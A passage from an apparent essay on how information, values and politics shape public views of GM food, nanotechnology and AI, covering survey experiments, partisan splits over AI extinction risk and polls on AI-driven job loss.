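Fernbach and colleagues asked another 499 Americans about climate change and found no such pattern. Neither actual nor self-rated knowledge reliably predicted who rejected the scientific consensus, but politics did. On a seven-point scale of disagreement with the consensus, conservatives averaged 4.22 and liberals 1.92. The two groups hardly differed over GM food. The researchers suggested that once an issue has become partisan, people's views depend more on their political side and less on what they know.

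### Opponents who say nothing would change their minds

If people object to a technology on principle, correcting their factual mistakes should make little difference. Scott and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2013 and could classify 803 of them by their answers to questions about genetically engineering plants and animals. Of these, 64% opposed genetic engineering, and 71% of the opponents agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Scott and colleagues called this last group absolutists.

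The absolutists also felt more disgust. After reading about people eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk, they rated their disgust at an average of 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters. Scott and colleagues concluded that many opponents are insensitive to evidence. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin later found that even larger majorities of opponents in France (93%) and Germany (87%) said consequences would not matter.

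There are good reasons to doubt that the absolutists would oppose GM food whatever its consequences, as they say they would. In Scott and colleagues' own data, perceived risk predicted support for restricting GM food far better than disgust did, with standardised coefficients of 0.55 and 0.12. *No Absolutism Here* (2016), a published reply, reported that among the absolutists, perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in moral judgements as disgust did.

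The question's wording may also lead people to overstate their opposition. When Scott and colleagues asked about fishing methods that kill dolphins, 72% of respondents gave absolutist answers. It is hard to believe that so many would let people starve to save a dolphin. People may agree with "no matter how great the benefits" simply because it is the strongest way the survey lets them say no. Many opponents of GM food also probably eat it regularly, knowingly or not, since many packaged foods in the United States contain GM maize and soya.

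Scott and colleagues tried to change people's minds in a pilot study with 355 online workers. Some participants first rated ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness caused by vitamin A deficiency and help to end hunger. The others answered the questions about absolutism first. Of those who had read the arguments, 29% were absolutists, compared with 35% of those who had not yet read them. With a sample this small, the difference could easily be chance, but the study could also easily have missed a real effect. The absolutists found even the best arguments unpersuasive.

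All ten arguments concerned risks and benefits, so someone who objects that scientists are playing God could accept them all and still object. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, which Inbar, Scott and Rozin presented at a 2019 conference, reported that opposition did respond to counter-arguments aimed at the moral objections. An argument may therefore fail because it disputes a premise the listener never relied on, and that failure is little evidence of whether the listener is open to argument. A conversation, including one with a chatbot, can adjust to each person's objections in a way a printed list cannot.

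### Three weeks of lessons

In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019) tested the deficit model by randomly assigning people to learn the science. They first surveyed 677 Americans and found that knowledge of GM technology predicted approval (coefficient 0.22) better than general science knowledge did (0.14). A liking for natural food predicted disapproval much more strongly (−0.50). Further surveys in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States also linked knowledge of GM technology to approval.

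For the experiment they recruited 231 American undergraduates, of whom 160 provided the data for the main analysis. It ran for five weeks:

1. In the first week the students completed tests of knowledge and attitudes.
2. In each of the next three weeks, half took a short online lesson on genes, DNA and how scientists modify them. The other half took lessons on nutrition and metabolism.
3. In the fifth week everyone repeated the tests.

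The GM lessons used videos and graphics that did not call the food safe or unsafe, and encouraged students to decide for themselves.

| Average score | GM lessons, week 1 | GM lessons, week 5 | Nutrition lessons, week 1 | Nutrition lessons, week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude | 4.60 | 5.06 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Perceived risk | 3.67 | 3.07 | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Correct answers about GM food, out of 14 | 4.77 | 6.32 | 4.48 | 5.20 |

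By the end, students who had taken the GM lessons were 0.41 standard deviations more favourable to GM food than the others and saw 0.35 standard deviations less risk in it. Both differences are several times larger than the 0.07 correlation that Allum and colleagues found between knowledge of biology and attitudes to GM food, although correlations and differences in standard deviations are not directly comparable. A test of automatic associations, which measured how quickly students paired GM food with pleasant or unpleasant words, showed no change.

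Because students were randomly assigned to their lessons, this study is much better evidence than any survey that learning changes attitudes. However, the students took part for course credit, nearly a quarter had dropped out by the last week, and McPhetres and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. After three weeks of lessons on GM technology, students could also have guessed how the researchers hoped their answers would change. The final test came soon after the last lesson, so the change may have faded later.

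It is also unclear which part of the lessons changed students' views. McPhetres and colleagues credit neutral facts, and note that earlier campaigns that stressed the benefits and low risks of GM food left opinion more divided. But they chose their material to help students answer the knowledge quiz, which covered the regulation and benefits of GM food as well as the biology. Learning about regulators may have reassured some students.

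Unlike the pilot study's list of arguments, which took a few minutes, the lessons lasted several weeks and supplied premises from which students reached their own conclusions. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this explains the different results. Still, the experiment shows that facts can matter, at least among students and on an issue that the political parties had not taken up.

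### Balanced information about nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, raised the same question in the 2000s. Few Americans knew much about it, but those who did were more likely to think it was safe. Many commentators expected others to view it more favourably as they learned more.

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and colleagues tested this prediction in an experiment described in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*. About 80% of the 1,850 participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Yet about 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits, much as people had opinions on the invented Public Affairs Act.

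Some participants gave their opinion without any information about risks and benefits, while others first read a balanced account of both. The researchers also asked about cultural values on two scales. One runs from hierarchical (comfortable with authority and differences in rank) to egalitarian. The other runs from individualist (people should look after themselves) to communitarian (society should look after everyone).

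Reading the account divided participants but did not make them more favourable overall. Hierarchical and individualist people who had read it were more favourable than similar people who had not, while egalitarian and communitarian people who had read it were less favourable. Americans already disagreed along the same lines about other environmental and technological risks.

Kahan's explanation, called cultural cognition, is that people's values guide which information they look for and how they interpret it. People who admire private enterprise have a reason to play down industrial dangers, because taking them seriously would invite regulation, while people who think companies have too much power have a reason to take those dangers seriously. When both groups read the same information, each gives more weight to the parts that suit them. Their first reaction may be a quick feeling for or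 against a technology, which then affects how they interpret the facts, as in the affect heuristic.

This also suggests why well-informed people liked nanotechnology. The experiment found that people with pro-technology values were much more likely to be familiar with it already. In the Cultural Cognition Project's view, commentators who expected familiarity to produce approval had confused cause and effect. Readers could misinterpret the surveys of GM food in the same way.

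Kahan has argued that people also gain socially from biased reading of this kind. One citizen's opinion on climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose them friends. This explanation fits nanotechnology less well than climate change, because people know what their friends think about climate change, but hardly anyone's friends had a view on nanotechnology. A simpler explanation is that participants learned from the account that nanotechnology was an industrial technology with possible side effects, and applied their existing attitude to such technologies.

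Who makes an argument can change how much it divides people. In a later experiment on vaccination against the human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer, Kahan and colleagues attributed the arguments for and against to invented experts. Participants divided most when each argument came from an expert who seemed to share the values of the people inclined to accept it. They divided less when the researchers swapped the experts.

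### Opposed groups that move together

Most later evidence contradicts the nanotechnology result's suggestion that giving everyone the same facts could make disagreement worse. *Persuasion in Parallel*, by the political scientist Alexander Coppock, collects a large set of survey experiments. In a typical one, a random half of the participants read an article or a set of facts arguing for one side of an issue. Coppock then estimates the effect separately for groups that disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans.

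The groups usually move toward the message by similar amounts. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, and a good argument raises each figure by 5 points. Most Republicans are still opposed, and the gap is still 40 points. Someone looking only at the gap would conclude that the argument had failed, even though it raised support in both parties.

Coppock and Andrew Guess also looked directly for backlash, in which a message makes its opponents more opposed. The best-known evidence for it was a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper with 48 students, half for the death penalty and half against. All the students read about two studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they do not. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better done, and both reported becoming more convinced of their original view. But the experiment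 had no comparison group, since every student read evidence on both sides, and it relied on the students' own estimates of how far their views had moved. Guess and Coppock randomly varied which evidence people saw, and found no backlash over the death penalty, gun control or the minimum wage.

The two bodies of work conflict less than they first appear to, because Coppock's messages mostly argued for one side, while Kahan's account contained reasons for both. Suppose the benefits in such an account raise one group's approval by 6 points and the risks lower it by 3, while in another group the benefits raise it by 3 and the risks lower it by 6. Both groups have responded to every fact in the expected direction, but one ends up 3 points more favourable and the other 3 points less. This would require the groups to weigh the same facts quite differently, which Coppock seldom finds. Such differences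 may be more likely for a new technology, because people who have never thought about it must decide what it resembles.

The nanotechnology experiment is also a single study, and differences in how groups respond to a text are much harder to measure accurately than the average response. Coppock's conclusion rests on many more experiments, although most were about familiar political issues. His conclusion is about information, which he treats separately from signals about which side a group is on. Those signals may push opposed groups apart.

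### The new divide over AI

The deficit model makes no clear prediction for AI. Most scientists said the public was too worried about GM food. Some of the best-known AI researchers think the public is not worried enough about AI, but others disagree, so better-informed people could become either more or less afraid.

In 2023, AI resembled GM food in having no clear political side. That has changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the share of people concerned about AI causing the end of humanity:

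| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Views differ by party too. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also from September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Neither line of research explains the change by itself. If liberals and conservatives had heard the same news and reacted as people do in Coppock's experiments, concern would have risen in both groups. If they had divided as Kahan's participants did, conservatives should have become less worried. Instead, their concern barely moved. Perhaps they heard different things from liberals, or perhaps the same news alarmed them while something else reassured them. (The polls also questioned different people each time. If worried moderates had begun to call themselves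 liberals, the gap would have widened without anyone changing their mind, though that could hardly account for all of a 19-point rise.)

One candidate is party cues, which are signals from political leaders about what their side thinks. They can strongly influence people who know little else about an issue. For example, mentioning President Obama split opinion on a law that did not exist. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the heads of several large technology companies attended his inauguration. These events could have given liberals a reason to distrust AI and conservatives a reason to worry less about it.

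But Republican leaders have sent mixed messages on AI. Senator Josh Hawley and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon have both attacked the AI industry, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI laws. When the Pew Research Center asked about AI in daily life in mid-2025, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited. That question is much broader than one about human extinction, but the result suggests that a new president did not immediately divide the public on AI.

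Distrust of the companies is another possible explanation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Liberals make up a much smaller share of the country than that, so many moderates and conservatives must also distrust these leaders. Widespread distrust can help explain why concern is high overall, but it could explain the gap only if it had grown faster among liberals or worried them more.

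Kahan's theory suggests a third explanation. Egalitarians tend to be suspicious of powerful industries, and by 2026 AI had become a very powerful one. These values change slowly and produced no gap in 2023, so people's idea of AI may have changed instead. Someone who pictured a clever program in 2023 might now picture a handful of enormous companies, and judge AI by their attitude to big business. Something similar seems to have happened when people first read about nanotechnology.

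People who disagree about how much to worry about AI can still agree on policy. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed this. Conservatives make up about a third of American adults, so most of them must support the standards even if every opponent is a conservative. Many people who do not expect AI to end humanity evidently see other reasons to regulate it.

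To help separate these explanations, researchers could give people the same argument about AI risk and randomly attribute it to President Trump, a leading Democrat, the head of an AI company or nobody. If cues cause the gap between liberals and conservatives, changing the name should change the size of the gap, while the unattributed argument should move both groups about equally and leave the gap unchanged. If the gap exists because liberals have already heard the argument and conservatives have not, the unattributed argument should move conservatives more and shrink the gap.

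## Job loss: why most people expect it and what could change their minds

Americans fear job loss more than any other effect of AI. In a survey of nearly 52,000 people that the AI company Anthropic (2026) ran in late 2025, 64% of Americans had this fear, and it was the most common fear in every state. People know far more about work than about genes or nanoparticles, because most adults have had a job and many have now tried doing part of one with AI.

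Most people expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults on this question. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a similar question over a shorter horizon. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes an Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults, also from June, about job loss in people's own households. Quinnipiac University's March poll covered both jobs in general and people's own jobs.

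| Poll | Question | Latest answer | Earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park (Pew) | Will AI lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the US over 20 years? | 71% fewer | 64% in 2024 |
| Gallup | Will AI reduce the number of US jobs over 10 years? | 79% yes | 73% in 2025 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Will AI bring a decrease, an increase or little change in "the number of job opportunities for people"? | 70% decrease | 56% in April 2025 |
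| Quinnipiac University Poll, workers only | "How concerned are you that artificial intelligence may make your job obsolete"? | 30% very or somewhat | 21% in April 2025 |
| Reuters (Ipsos) | Do you worry that AI could put you or someone in your household out of work? | 53% yes | None given |

Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac worded the general question differently but got similar answers, whereas estimates of extinction risk differed fifteenfold between pollsters. People's tendency to agree with whatever a survey states can't explain the result, because Pew and Quinnipiac made them choose between opposite outcomes. Only 5% of Pew's respondents expected more jobs. But none of the questions covered how many jobs would be lost or for how long, so someone who expects slightly fewer cashiers and someone who expects mass unemployment would both answer "fewer jobs".

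The trend is harder to judge than the level. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs* (2026) notes that few surveys have repeated the same question for long. Gallup's figure fell from 75% to 73% in 2025, so part of the latest rise is a recovery from that dip.

In Pew's surveys, young adults used to be less pessimistic than middle-aged people, but no longer are. The share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, about the same as among people aged 30 to 64 and higher than the 63% among people aged 65 and over. Gallup found that the share among under-30s rose 13 points in a single year to 75%, but it was still below the 84% among people aged 45 to 59. In Quinnipiac's poll the youngest were the most pessimistic, with 81% of Generation Z (adults born since 1997) expecting a decrease, compared with 57% of people born before 1946. Quinnipiac's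 results may differ because it asked about "job opportunities", and someone looking for a first job might think opportunities are disappearing faster than jobs.

### What AI experts and economists expect

AI experts are less pessimistic than the public about the total number of jobs, though not about every occupation. Pew Research Center asked both groups about the next 20 years for its April 2025 report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The experts were 1,013 people living in the United States who had presented or published at AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, according to *Americans see lots of reasons to worry about AI, Pew survey finds*.

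| Share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| In the US overall | 64% | 39% |
| For cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| For journalists | 59% | 60% |
| For truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| For lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| For teachers | 43% | 31% |

Experts were much more likely than the public to expect job losses among truck drivers and lawyers. Yet a third of experts thought AI would make little difference to the total number of jobs, and 19% expected more jobs. Many experts must therefore believe that other jobs will replace those lost, or that the losses will be small. They agree with the public that AI will take over much existing work, but disagree about how this will affect the total number of jobs.

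Expertise in AI is of limited use for predicting job loss. Someone can know what AI can do without knowing how employers and customers will respond to it, and people who make their living from AI have a reason to think well of it.

Most economists still saw little disruption in the job market but had started to take the possibility seriously, according to a press report quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026). He also describes *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper based on a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public.

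The economists in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.2% in 2050 if AI progresses slowly. If it progresses rapidly, they expected 55.0%, with a range from 45.5% to 61.0%. Participation falls even with slow progress, so AI accounts for only part of the decline.

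The specialists in that survey disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Tawil lists other unknowns behind the conflicting forecasts, including how quickly firms adopt AI, how much it costs and how well workers adapt.

Pessimism about jobs does not seem to depend on high expectations of AI. In Pew's surveys, 74% of the experts but only 17% of the public thought it very or extremely likely that AI would make people more productive. Similarly, in Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 91% of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults, although the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

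People can expect large job losses even if they think AI will be mediocre. A freelance writer who suspected that AI was part of the reason she lost a job told Reuters that people cared less and less about the quality of the work. On this view, AI only has to be cheap enough for employers to put up with its faults. The view doesn't depend on AI becoming better than humans at most things, so evidence about AI's latest abilities may do little to change the minds of people who hold it.

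### Where the expectation comes from

The belief that jobs will be lost predates ChatGPT. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed 5,147 workers and job seekers in the United States and Germany in early 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and only about 10% expected it to reduce unemployment. In the 2017 poll by Northeastern University and Gallup, most Americans also expected job losses. Experience with chatbots may have strengthened the belief since.

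People have worried about losing work to machines since the early factories. *Configuration Work* (2025) treats today's anxiety as another round of that worry, and argues that AI companies help keep predictions of "the end of work" in circulation. But people can draw opposite lessons from past automation, depending on whether they remember the weavers who lost their trade or the new occupations that followed.

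Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI* that a country's past experience with robots could affect what its workers expect from AI, though they did not test the idea. They point out that many American studies found that robots replaced workers, while research on Japan found that robots increased employment by helping the industries that used them to grow.

Another possible source is the way people naturally think about the economy. *How People Think about the Economy* (Boyer, 2021) presents a theory that Boyer developed with the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen. They argue that human minds evolved automatic ways of dealing with cheating, sharing, ownership and rivalry when people lived in small groups. News about trade or unemployment triggers these reactions, and the resulting intuitions make some economic claims feel right to people who have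 never studied economics.

One such claim is that the number of jobs is fixed, so every task a machine takes over permanently leaves less work for people. But when machines make something cheaper, customers have money left over to spend on other things, and producing those things takes work. The more careful argument for lasting job loss is about whether people or machines will do that work.

Boyer and Petersen discuss the assumption of a fixed number of jobs in connection with immigrants, so applying it to machines goes beyond what they say. People may resent immigrants as members of a rival group, and it is less natural to see software that way. But the same arithmetic applies, because if the number of jobs is fixed, every job a machine takes leaves one fewer for people. Boyer and Petersen also mention that people tend to overlook opportunity costs, meaning what they give up by using something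 one way instead of another. The comparative-advantage reply to fears about AI is entirely about opportunity costs, which may be one reason it sounds like a trick to many people.

Some people who expect job loss may have no theory behind it. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. About 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Asked to describe in their own words how automation and AI would affect the labour market, 37% gave a pessimistic answer, 23% a balanced one and 11% an optimistic one. The other 30% did not know or gave an answer that fit none of these groups, though some of them may just not have wanted to type a reply. The researchers also offered a reward for correctly choosing, from three options, how language models such as ChatGPT work. Only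 24% chose the correct answer, prediction, compared with the third who would be expected to get it right by guessing.

News of layoffs gives people examples of job loss without much explanation. The Reuters poll followed a series of job cuts that companies had linked to AI, including a 17% staff cut at the software firm Intuit. Such announcements are easy to remember, whereas thousands of small firms hiring one person each don't make the news. This is the same availability effect that made people overestimate murders. Companies also have an interest in attributing layoffs to AI, because that sounds better to investors than falling sales.

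Businesses themselves have overestimated AI's effect on jobs. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 32% of those surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. Yet the share expecting a reduction over the following year rose to 39% in 2026.

Using AI at work provides more direct evidence. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026). On average, workers put the chance of losing their own job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The average was 25% among those who used it at work and 18% among those who did not. Among people of similar backgrounds in the same broad type of occupation, each extra ten hours of use per week was associated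 with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher.

The more worried users were also more likely to have AI do programming, mathematics or technology design, while the less worried were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think people become afraid when they watch AI do the central part of their job, and less afraid when it helps them with a draft. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* found that the most worried workers were those who relied on AI for some tasks but felt they had gained little productivity from it, while those who felt they had gained most were relatively optimistic.

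Neither survey shows that using AI causes fear of job loss. Employers may push AI hardest in the jobs they most hope to automate, and a broad category such as "computer and mathematical occupations" contains both safe and vulnerable jobs. Still, it is plausible that workers learn what AI can do by using it. If so, some of them have good evidence for one premise of the job-loss argument, that AI can do their tasks at a lower cost, but no evidence from that experience about what work will exist afterwards.

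### One's own job and everybody else's

In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% of Americans expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned about their own job. These answers are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would nine-tenths of the workers who expected to keep theirs. The Reuters figure of 53% falls in between partly because a household can contain several workers, so people have more jobs to worry about.

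The two worries also have different causes. Arntz and colleagues found only a weak link between them in 2019. Fear for one's own job depended on what the job was like, but fear of rising unemployment did not. In the United States, people on the left were about 0.2 standard deviations more worried about unemployment than people on the right with similar jobs and backgrounds. In Germany, this worry was not linked to political views.

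Quinnipiac's 2026 figures suggest that this is still the case:

| | Expect fewer job opportunities | Workers concerned about their own job |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 78% | 24% |
| Republicans | 61% | 26% |
| White-collar workers | 71% | 32% |
| Blue-collar workers | 73% | 22% |
| Generation Z | 81% | 26% |

The parties differ by 17 points over jobs in general but hardly at all over people's own jobs. People in different types of work differ more over their own jobs than over jobs in general. The figures for workers come from only 800 people, so the smaller gaps could be chance, and Reuters did find a party gap over household job loss (61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans). Still, the pattern makes sense. A bookkeeper can judge how much of bookkeeping a machine could do, but nobody knows the whole economy that well, so when people are asked about jobs in general they may rely more on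 their attitude to AI, big companies or the government of the day.

People may also have a simpler bias, thinking that bad things happen mostly to others. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, proposes using heavy users of AI to separate three explanations. If seeing AI work makes the danger feel real, more of heavy users' fear for society should carry over to themselves. If noticing AI's mistakes reassures them, less of that fear should carry over. If people just discount dangers to themselves, use should make no difference. Hartley and colleagues found that fear for one's own job rises with use, which fits the first explanation, but confirming it would also require knowing whether the same people had become more afraid for everyone else.

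Estimates in that survey varied widely around the 20% average. More than half of the workers who did not use AI put their risk below 5%, so a minority with very high estimates must have pulled the average up. The average also seems too high when compared with other survey results. In a 2024 survey by the New York Fed, Americans put their chance of losing their job for any reason in the next year at 13%, which comes to about 24% over two years. If both figures were right, AI would account for most of that risk, and bankruptcy, recession, bad management and all other causes would account for little. The surveys covered different people at different times, but many workers probably chose a number that felt about right without calculating it.

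### What forecasts and reasons changed

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether plain forecasts could change 2,440 American adults' minds about job loss. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group read no forecast.

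According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), the forecasts together made people more concerned about technological unemployment. Nearer dates did not generally cause more concern than distant ones, and no forecast changed support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast clearly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. Without reasons to support it, a startling date may only have made the source seem less credible.

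Zhang had found something similar in three earlier experiments, described in Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Making people more aware of automation at work did not reduce their opposition to globalisation or increase their support for policies to prepare workers. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs. Keeping those views can be reasonable, because learning that robots threaten jobs gives someone no reason to conclude that imports don't.

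Aoki and colleagues tested how much a single statistic changes people's forecasts of job loss. In 2024 they asked full-time employees, 2,399 in the United States and 1,726 in Japan, what share of current jobs generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years. They then told some people that a well-known study put the share at 14%, told the others 47%, and asked everyone again. For the ten-year forecast, 46% of the Americans and 59% of the Japanese did not change their answer. The rest changed theirs little on average. Among Americans who began with the same forecast, those who read "47%" gave a final forecast only about 2 points higher than those who read "14%". In Japan the difference was just under 4 points.

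The researchers gave participants the figure without naming the study, saying when the jobs would be lost or explaining how anyone had arrived at it. The original studies estimated how many jobs were exposed to automation, which is a weaker claim than that AI would replace them. Americans who felt confident in their first ten-year forecast revised it less than the others did, as one would expect if people weigh an unsourced figure against what they already think. In Japan, workers who raised their forecasts also became more willing to use AI at work. American workers who raised theirs did not, but they expected less demand for their own jobs in the short term.

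Arntz and colleagues came closer to giving people an argument. In their 2019 survey, one randomly chosen group read that digital technology does not necessarily reduce employment, because it can make a firm more competitive and lead it to employ more people. The text cited a published study of robots in 17 countries, which found that total working hours had not fallen. This group was 0.15 standard deviations less worried about rising unemployment than a group that read nothing, enough to move a person with median worry to about the 44th percentile. Most of the change came from the people who had been most pessimistic about technology, and a follow-up survey found no sign that it had worn off.

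Another group read that robots had shifted work from less qualified to more qualified people. This text had little effect, probably because around 90% of respondents already expected automation to affect workers unequally.

The change in worry is small compared with the effect of three weeks of lessons on GM food, but it took only a short text. It's unclear how much of the change came from the reason and how much from the study behind it, since everyone in the group read both. Separating the two would require another group that read only the finding. The reason also assumes that a more competitive firm needs extra workers, but if AI can do the additional tasks too, the firm can grow without hiring. This problem matters more for AI than for factory robots.

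The information that changed people's worries affected their policy views differently depending on their existing attitudes to technology. Optimists became less supportive of government intervention, while readers with neutral views became somewhat more supportive. Pessimists' support did not change, even though they were the ones whose fear of unemployment had fallen. Arntz and colleagues inferred that people draw different conclusions from the same information.

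Battiston and colleagues had more success changing what people wanted from government, at least in general terms. They randomly assigned people to read one of three invented political statements or none. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. It raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% among people who read nothing. It also raised the share who mentioned job losses when giving their reasons by 12.1 points. A statement that described possible good and bad effects raised the two shares by 4.0 and 5.5 points, and an optimistic one lowered them by 2.6 and 2.9.

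People may only have been repeating what they had just read, as Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers would predict. The policy results support this suspicion, because all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar amounts. Reading about the subject seems to have made people more supportive of action in general, without much changing which policies they preferred. There were exceptions, such as a tax on robots, over which readers of the optimistic and pessimistic statements clearly differed. None of the statements made people more willing to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced ones made them slightly less willing.

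A demonstration may work differently. Battiston and colleagues mention an experiment by Anelli and others (2025) that showed workers videos of language models doing the most common core task of their occupation. The videos gave workers specific information about the cause of the threat. They affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, which are aimed at that cause, but not for ordinary redistribution.

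Forecasts may do so little to change policy views because they don't help people choose between policies. Someone who believes that "AI will replace many workers by 2030" could support retraining those workers, paying everyone an income, slowing AI down or leaving things alone, and the forecasts gave no reasons to prefer any of these. Another explanation for the null results is that most people already expected job loss, so they learned little from a forecast of it.

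### What has happened to jobs so far

By late 2026 there was no sign of mass unemployment from AI, but there were signs of trouble for young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no visible fall in total employment. Young people can lose opportunities without mass unemployment because a firm that needs fewer people can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone.

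Other evidence points to different causes. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to it. Brookings' review of recent studies, *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first*, describes work by Iscenko and Millet (2026). They found that American job advertisements had fallen further in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They think rising interest rates explain the timing better.

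Hartley and colleagues compared changes in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and found that AI had no statistically significant effect on job advertisements or layoffs. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out large-scale displacement, but not a small effect. An average across all workers could also hide losses among the youngest.

The data so far are fairly strong evidence against the fear that AI will take one's own job within two years. If the average worker's estimate in March 2026 was right, about one in five workers would lose their job to AI by March 2028, and nothing in the data suggests that pace. The data are much weaker evidence against most people's belief that AI will cause job losses over the next 10 or 20 years. A technology can spread for years before employers reorganise around it, and AI has been changing quickly. The Brookings review also notes that the studies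 cover occupations that exist today. They would miss new kinds of work, and the dispute about lasting job loss is largely about whether people or AI will do that work.

### Being right and knowing why

If AI has caused there to be fewer jobs in 2046, the 71% in Pew's survey will have been right, but perhaps for very different reasons. One person might have assumed that there is a fixed amount of work. By the same reasoning, tractors and spreadsheets should have caused permanent unemployment, so this person would have been right about AI partly by luck, which is a poor reason to trust their next prediction. Another might have noticed that AI, unlike a tractor, could learn the new jobs as fast as people invented them.

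Boyer and Petersen observe that when people without economic training hold correct beliefs, those beliefs need explaining as much as the mistaken ones do. A majority can be right because it has noticed evidence for a claim or because the claim suits an intuition that happens to fit the facts, and polls don't distinguish between the two.

A person may reasonably expect job loss on the word of employers who announce it and economists who have begun to take it seriously. But the sources disagree, so that person has to decide whether an optimistic economist is answering the right question, which takes some understanding of the arguments.

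People can also understand one part of the argument about job loss without understanding the rest. A programmer who has watched AI write her code understands why her employer might need fewer programmers, perhaps better than an economist does. She could say what would prove her wrong, such as the code needing constant repairs. But she can't learn from this experience whether there will be less work overall, because that depends on what the programmers who lose their jobs do next.

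The difference affects what people ask governments to do. In the survey for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining. The public supported those as well as a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Someone who has considered whether new work will appear and is unsure may sensibly back all of these as insurance, but someone who has never considered the question would naturally back them all too.

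## Films and scenarios: what people learn from stories

Workers can see for themselves how AI does part of their job, but since AI has never taken power from humanity, many people's picture of that probably comes from films. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spaceship's computer kills its crew, and in *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network starts a nuclear war. Such films may lead people to believe that AI is dangerous without arguing for it, a process psychologists call narrative persuasion.

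### Why absorbed readers object less

Green and Brock (2000) proposed in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* that stories change beliefs by absorbing people, and called this absorption "transportation." Someone weighing an argument compares each claim with what they already know, but an absorbed reader is picturing the events and caring about the characters, which leaves little attention or desire to object. The events may also feel like personal experience, and readers who like a character may come to share that character's outlook.

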